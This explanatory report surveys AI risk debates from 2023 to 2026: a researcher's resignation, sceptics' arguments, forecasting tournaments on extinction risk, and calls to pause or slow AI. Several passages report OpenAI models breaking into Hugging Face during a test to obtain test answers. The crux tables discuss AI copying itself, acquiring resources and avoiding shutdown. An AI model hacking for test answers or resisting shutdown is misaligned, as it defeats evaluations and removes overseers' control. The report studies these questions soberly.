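Unusually, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His period probably ends around 2036, several years after Coxon's "end of the decade", though some coverage did not make the difference clear. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than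 I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the posts' reach at more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September, paddo counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received. The posts clearly drew far more attention than earlier warnings, although view counts can include the same person more than once and don't measure agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

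Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and attributed the stronger reaction this time to the posts' reach and the political climate. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by Coxon. Newport also recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 had been certain that runaway self-improvement was months away, an example of how an insider's sincere warning can be wrong about timing.

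### Did Coxon act alone?

Critics soon accused Coxon of being part of an organised campaign. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made the most detailed case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that the press had the order of events backwards. In his account, Coxon came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and treats AI as one of the greatest threats to the future, and then took jobs at AI companies. He was not a programmer who had become alarmed by his work.

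Goertzel's evidence was that Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021, and had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship the next year from a foundation that supports effective altruist causes. Goertzel admitted that the exact figure was online gossip, since records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public. The claim that Coxon timed his resignation for maximum effect was a guess. Still, if Goertzel is right about his background, Coxon was already worried, like Amodei, and is a poor example of someone whom better AI frightened for the first time. That would not make him dishonest, and Goertzel himself thought his fears seemed heartfelt.

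The more serious accusation was that Coxon was working with an outside organisation, which he had said he was not. On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. One unnamed source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, timed to coincide with Coxon's announcement, according to a copy of the post in SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

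If Coxon posted alone and woke up to a hundred million views, he might well have accepted help with interviews afterwards, so his denial could have been true when he made it. Advance bookings for Soares would be much harder to reconcile with that denial, but the claim that there were any depends on one anonymous source. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, replied that no fake grassroots campaign could get so many views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a much better image. That is a reasonable argument that the audience was real, but it doesn't show whether anyone helped Coxon plan the announcement. Even if someone did, that wouldn't affect Hubinger's estimate or Anthropic's lack of a plan, because Hubinger confirmed both himself while still working there.

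### Those who stayed sceptical

LeCun has disagreed with his fellow Turing Award winners throughout. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." By then, however, he was suggesting that human-level AI might take several years or a decade, whereas in 2023 he had spoken of decades. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds a kind of AI other than language models.

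In a public debate in June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued that AI did not pose an existential threat, and Bengio argued that it did. Hofstadter described his despair about AI the same month, so he and Mitchell, his former student, had reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same models.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By October 2023 he was accusing large companies of stoking fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. He has since argued that overblown fears lead to harmful rules. Ng seems to have kept the same view of the danger while becoming more opposed to the people warning about it.

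Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, became known for criticising AI products that did not work as advertised. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor accepted that AI could transform society, but expected that this would take decades and that people would remain in control. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in 2023 that AI might match people on many tests within five years. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by promoting stories about the end of the world.

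Nearly all of these statements predate the Hugging Face attack. They show that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the early agents did not convince these people that catastrophe was likely. We can't predict from them how the same people would respond to a warning shot.

| What changed | Who | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline, with alarm following | Hinton, Bengio, Hofstadter | AI improved far sooner than expected |
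| Timeline, with little sign of greater alarm | Chollet, LeCun | For Chollet, models that adapt to unfamiliar problems |
| Estimate of danger, upwards | Marcus | Reckless behaviour by a company's owner |
| Outlook, towards optimism | Bengio, by January 2026 | A possible technical solution |
| Urgency or preferred policy | Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg, Coxon | For Amodei, rapid progress and the Hugging Face attack |
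| No clear change on danger | Mitchell, Ng, Narayanan, Huang | They did not find the case for catastrophe convincing |

### Why famous cases mislead

Journalists report when an AI pioneer becomes frightened of AI, but seldom when one thinks about it for another year and still isn't worried. A list of well-known changes of mind will therefore overrepresent people who became alarmed, even if just as many others quietly became less worried.

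The 2022 and 2023 waves of Grace's surveys were conducted before and after Hinton's and Bengio's announcements, and researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction was the same in both. Most of the field had changed its timelines and little else, though someone following the news in 2023 could have concluded that researchers in general were becoming more alarmed.

Some selection works the other way. Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and he was 75, with little to lose professionally. A younger researcher who had the same worries but needed the salary might say nothing, or mention them only in an anonymous survey. Even a complete list of famous people would be a small and unrepresentative sample, with few women, few researchers outside North America, and hardly anyone who works on ordinary applications of AI.

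### Who benefits from saying it?

Almost everyone quoted on AI risk has something to gain from being believed. A company head who calls AI dangerous is also calling the product powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders called for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Musk had a financial interest when he gave his endorsement, because his business rents data centre capacity to Anthropic. Huang sells chips that would be less valuable in a slowdown, and LeCun's company will do better if investors believe language models are a dead end.

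Critics of the industry have interests too. They may depend on donors or book sales, and Coxon told TIME that he hoped to work on telling the public what the coming years would look like. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to spread their message. In late 2025, David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by wealthy effective altruists, according to Fortune (2025). Such a campaign might influence some Americans, but it is a poor explanation for why people in so many countries became more nervous about AI after ChatGPT's release.

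Money has also gone to the other side. Obsolete reports that marketing agencies working for Build American AI, a group tied to an industry-backed political fund, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave that fund $25 million, though OpenAI denies any affiliation with it.

Motives alone can't show whether a claim is true, but some statements deserve more weight because they go against the speaker's interests. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, which strict limits on AI would probably make less valuable. Hubinger publicly admitted that his employer had no plan for its central problem. Altman's 2015 warning is also more credible than his later ones in one respect, because he had no AI company to promote when he made it.

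## Why has better AI not persuaded some informed sceptics?

Many informed sceptics already expected AI to become extremely capable, so its progress gives them little reason to change their minds. They doubt that capable AI would escape human control, or that it could destroy humanity this century if it did. The best evidence on this comes from two projects in which the Forecasting Research Institute paid sceptics and worried experts to debate each other and recorded how much their estimates changed.

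### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the organisers hoped that team discussions and cash prizes for accuracy would lead the two groups to agree. They also rewarded participants for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

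Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow this gap. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, but by a much smaller margin.

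By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

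Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024; superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The superforecasters' tendency to expect slow change seems to have made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen.

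There was almost no correlation between how accurate people's near-term forecasts were and how worried they were about long-term risks. This makes it hard to dismiss either side as bad at forecasting, but the test is limited because the accuracy scores mixed AI with climate and weapons, and the risk estimates dated from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute compared old estimates with new results, which can't show whether superforecasters who were surprised by the Olympiad result became more worried about extinction.

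### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament had failed because the discussion was too shallow. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and one participant hadn't noticed anyone who knew much about machine learning. So in April and May 2023 the Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

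It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read a long series of essays making the case for concern and could question AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side.

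Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI took control but left billions of people alive would not have counted.

Each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. The arguments also didn't cause all of the small change in estimates. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because policymakers and the public were starting to respond to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, so a better model had indirectly made some worried people more hopeful.

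The sceptics expected AI to become powerful. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Sceptics expected that a long tail of jobs would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly, and they thought people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

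The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40%, so much of the disagreement is about timing. One sceptic, James (all participants' names are aliases), said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Faster progress should matter to someone like James, since it could bring danger he expected after 2100 into this century. The project took place before there were working agents, so it can't show whether they changed the minds of sceptics like him.

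### What could close the gap?

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, turned the best into forecasting questions, and asked everyone how likely a "yes" was and what risk they would estimate if the answer were "yes". Nearly all the questions had a deadline of about 2030.

One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was worried about AI risk.

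| | Blake | Yael | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability of "yes", but Blake and Yael disagreed about that probability. The study used the geometric mean of their odds, √((0.15/0.85) × (0.315/0.685)) ≈ 0.285, which is equivalent to a probability of about 22%. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, so the answer should bring them about one point closer. The study gives 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because it took the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.

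A "no" would bring Blake and Yael closer by reassuring Yael, but a "yes" would move them further apart, because it would raise her estimate by nearly eight percentage points and his by only 0.02. Blake's estimate would change unusually little for a sceptic's. The median sceptic's would rise tenfold after a "yes", to 1%, but that sceptic thought a "yes" had only a 1% chance.

Few of the other questions did better for the median pair of opponents, and 15 of the 37 would be expected to widen the gap. The worst was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. Worried participants would find this very reassuring, but most sceptics would ignore it.

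Sceptics can be open-minded and still expect their estimates to change little. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average, weighted by probability, of the estimates they might hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate contributes the full 0.1% to that average. They should expect most news to leave them about as sceptical as before.

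### Power in the world and time to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the most developed case for staying calm. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will lead to catastrophe, but they reject the label of sceptic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their argument that a new ability has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it, all of which takes time. In their view, benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society gets many chances to correct mistakes. Better models don't remove these delays, because most of the obstacles lie outside the models.

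There is good evidence that AI adoption can be slow. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who is very worried about AI. In 2021 he predicted AI's technical progress remarkably well but was mostly wrong about its effects on society. Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met its standards for staff work, which suggests that in late 2026 models still performed better on tests than in jobs.

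*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. This supports their view that adoption is slow, but it also suggests that institutions can be slow to fix a known problem.

The events of 2026 weakened the argument most where it concerns software. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had adopted them and no organisation had reorganised itself around them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model tools and a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, but that would mean deployment can begin before the public or a regulator has any chance to intervene. The attack is much weaker evidence about physical power. It does not weaken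 some sceptics' objections that AI would need far better robots, or that killing every last person is hard.

Automated AI research is a harder test for the theory. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which is speeding up its work, though AI can't yet design and build its successor alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. But they argue in the main text that even this would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI would remain. Anthropic's results should therefore make them somewhat less confident, but do not refute their argument.

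They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events such as elections, arguing that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. This prediction is easier to check. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters on its benchmark, though not clearly ahead. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that organises many superforecasters, objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used figures from another forecasting site to estimate that the best AI systems scored about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals.

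So the prediction held at least until that summer. If people are near the limit, Narayanan and Kapoor should expect parity between AI and human forecasters. If AI clearly outperformed current teams of forecasters using ordinary software, that would count against their prediction.

### Containment, false alarms and motives

Several sceptics in the 2023 project thought that dangerous behaviour would show up early and that people would respond. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that people can control AI even if its goals are wrong, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. So far, humanity has survived every AI failure, and people have fixed many of them.

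That record is reassuring about AI that is too weak to do much damage. It is weaker evidence about systems that could hide their mistakes or resist correction, the danger Bostrom described. The Hugging Face attack also weakened the claim that developers can keep their models contained. But it did not cause a catastrophe, so it does not show whether people would recover from a worse one. Sceptics can also cite OpenAI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra, which were more reassuring.

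Sceptics also point to earlier alarms that came to nothing. Blake brought up Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. Doubting such predictions is a sensible starting point. In the tournament, simply predicting no change beat the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

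Y2K is an awkward example, because programmers spent years fixing the bug, and a disaster that people work to prevent can look like a false alarm afterwards. The worried group also preferred a different comparison. Many large mammals died out as humans spread across the world, so the arrival of a more intelligent species has often gone badly for the others. Neither case is similar enough to AI to settle much. The results of 2026 are another reason to distrust predictions of slow technical progress, but they aren't evidence of how often warnings of extinction are right.

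A more cynical reason for doubt is that the warnings help the companies that issue them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Jeremy Howard's argument that a company calling for a slowdown should stop its own staff from using its best model. Willison also linked to a report that Anthropic was limiting Claude's help with building frontier models. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could accelerate their own development, but the restriction also hinders competitors.

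The companies' behaviour in 2026 did little to remove this reason for doubt, but the doubt can't explain why researchers with nothing to sell are worried. It also wasn't among the main arguments sceptics gave in the 2023 project. They argued that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that long chains of theoretical reasoning often fail.

### What each side said would change its mind

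The next table gives median answers from Rosenberg and colleagues' study. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the sceptics initially put at 0.1% and the worried group at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk if it happens | Worried group's chance of it | Worried group's risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can plan to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
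| AI causes two disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 0.21% | 10% | 30% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
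| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

Sceptics would change their views most in response to AI doing serious harm, proof that it could evade control, or other superforecasters changing their minds. They said in 2023, when AI was still far from able to attempt a great mathematical problem, that AI solving one would barely affect their views. Progress on alignment would most reassure the worried group, which would also become a little less worried if there were no evidence by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

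These answers are rough. Participants spent about an hour on each of the first two questions but no more than ten minutes on the others. When the worried group first answered the question about two disasters, spending ten minutes on it, its median was 37%, not 17%. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Worried participants often said that new policies would make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because governments had started paying attention.

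The Hugging Face attack came closer than any other event of 2026 to what sceptics asked to see, but it does not meet the first condition in the table. Breaking into a website for test answers does not show that a model can copy itself or resist being turned off. Another question in the study was whether developers would try to disable an expensive model after it sought power, which could include autonomous hacking. Even if developers did try this, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.2%.

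It is harder to say what would persuade Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should affect anyone's view of their theory, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios only make sense to people who expect superintelligence. They do plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they accept that reaching those levels would test their theory much more severely. They would have trouble explaining an industry that then changed within months, but if the change took decades, better AI would have given them no reason to revise their view.

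## What have calls to pause or slow AI asked for, and what became of them?

No government or leading AI company has paused AI development in the way campaigners asked in 2023. Since then, the best-known requests have changed from a six-month halt to a ban on superintelligence until people can control it, and then to a call for the means to slow AI development. AI companies did not stop in response to the first two requests, but they have begun to act on parts of the third, mostly those a company can carry out without waiting for its rivals.

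### The six-month pause

The first big call to pause AI came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to cover every important developer. If companies could not arrange that quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium.

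Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. Developers could keep working on existing models and make them safer. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

Besides Bengio, Musk and Marcus, the signatories included Stuart Russell and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had collected 27,565 signatures by early May and more than 30,000 by September. The prominent signatories it listed included three research scientists at DeepMind and the head of Stability AI, which makes image generators, but nobody who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

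Critics immediately asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Future of Life Institute staff replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. They did not propose a number.

Another objection was that other countries would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, but it also said that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the pause had lasted until the rules were ready, this reply would no longer have applied.

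Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were far too modest. He wrote in TIME that the world should shut down large training runs indefinitely.

### What developers did in those six months

None of the leading developers announced a pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). In April Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's main request for a while, though apparently for its own reasons.

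Google did not pause, and in May it announced that it was training Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Meta and Anthropic released new models in July, both weaker than GPT-4, and Musk announced his own AI company the same month. In late September, just after the six months ended, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun". The letter probably didn't cause the acceleration, since ChatGPT's success had already given large technology companies a reason to hurry.

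No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months. But the signatories had asked companies to stop training such models, and outsiders could not observe training. Google was training a model during that time that was intended to surpass the best ones on sale.

Governments did not impose a moratorium either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview reposted in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, that the letter's key goal was to let people voice their fears without being ridiculed.

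Although this is convenient to say after a request has failed, the institute had already said in the letter's first week that proposing a pause could help build political will for other measures. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed in the short term but might be succeeding in the longer term, because the debate had deepened public unease. Worry did rise sharply that year, but the polls can't separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

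### A warning without a request

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning that did not require them to do anything. The one-sentence warning said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised it, published the text in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

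Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did executives from Microsoft and AI professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not. The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Because the statement was so short, people could sign it even if they disagreed about everything else, including whether to slow AI development.

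Critics often complained that such warnings distracted from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied in effect that people had to deal with both, and pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

The statement did not ask for any particular step or set a date, so it could hardly fail. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and went on building more capable models, which was consistent with what it said. Since then it has mainly been used by people who want much stronger measures, who cite it as evidence that the industry's own leaders take the risk of extinction seriously.

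### Stopping until it is safe

Other campaigners called for a pause without the six-month limit. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants governments to sign a treaty halting the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. In May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in 13 countries. TIME reported that about 20 people attended the one in London.

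Some protesters have made narrower demands. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, to promise to stop developing frontier models if every other major company did the same. Hassabis made no such promise during the strike.

Far more people supported a ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute proposed on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

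The unusually broad coalition included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute also listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition.

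Russell, who signed, denied that this was a ban and called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That describes the condition fairly, but a safety requirement that nobody knows how to meet works as a ban until someone finds a way to meet it.

The two conditions are also hard to apply. The signatories didn't specify who would impose the prohibition, who would decide that scientists agreed, or how to measure public support. Researchers disagree so widely about the danger that a broad consensus could take a very long time. The statement also defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement required this on only most tasks, which would make the ban apply sooner.

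A more basic problem is deciding where to stop. No model in 2025 came close to meeting either definition, so a company could keep improving its models and claim that it had not reached the forbidden point. It might be too late to stop the company by the time everyone agreed that it was about to reach that point.

### A treaty with numbers

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has tried to solve this problem by drawing the line much earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares renewed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) published the most detailed draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier detailed draft, combined a worldwide limit on computing power with principles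 from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how many arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations**, nobody could train a model at all. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times that many.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
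- **Below 10²²**, developers would need no permission.

To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models.

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that such methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3) and fall below the monitored range, so a limit on computing power alone would quickly become less effective.

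The restrictions would last, possibly for decades, until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of that might include alignment researchers solving problems for years and a cautious development project under global supervision. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the attempt by other means.

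Scher and colleagues concede that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. They argue against waiting because chips will spread and secret facilities may appear, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. They also acknowledge that cheating could one day force leaders to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

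*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a different criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It finds that they argue "far less fully" for a treaty being the best response, and for countries needing to adopt it now, than for superintelligence being catastrophic. Scher and colleagues' paper partly fills this gap by devoting much of its discussion to alternatives and the downsides of delay. But their case for acting now depends heavily on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, which is one of the most disputed questions.

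No country has adopted the plan. Its designers said from the start that the political will did not exist, and proposed starting with transparency measures and working up to a full agreement. On 23 September 2026, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, was still asking for a prohibition. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, told governments not to wait for another warning shot. That week, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation required "practical solutions".

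### Requests from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 people who worked at frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they did not say what should trigger a slowdown later.

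Their reason was that AI might soon do so much of the work of building better AI that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Society might then need a way to gain time. But they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had guessed that AI companies privately wanted a pause but felt unable to take one. Three years later, many employees of these companies were saying something similar in public.

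The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. On the day of publication, 533 of the 1,134 people who had signed worked at Anthropic, and 267 withheld their names. The total later passed 1,300.

The AI workers who asked for Washington's help wanted different things. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

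Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped people from rival companies agree on it. The wording also left the details to others. By August the think tank IFP had filled in some of them, recommending that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

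1. **Outside evaluators inside each company.** They would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. **Coordination among companies in democratic countries.** They would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stood in the way.
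3. **Agreements with authoritarian governments**, as far as countries could verify them.

Amodei described several possible international agreements, summarised in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require developers to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

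He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he thought researchers would have learned little about controlling dangerous AI by studying them. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to think alignment researchers would make better use of a pause now. It is a weaker argument against the rest of the 2023 request, because governments could have started setting up regulators and tracking computing power without a more dangerous model to study.

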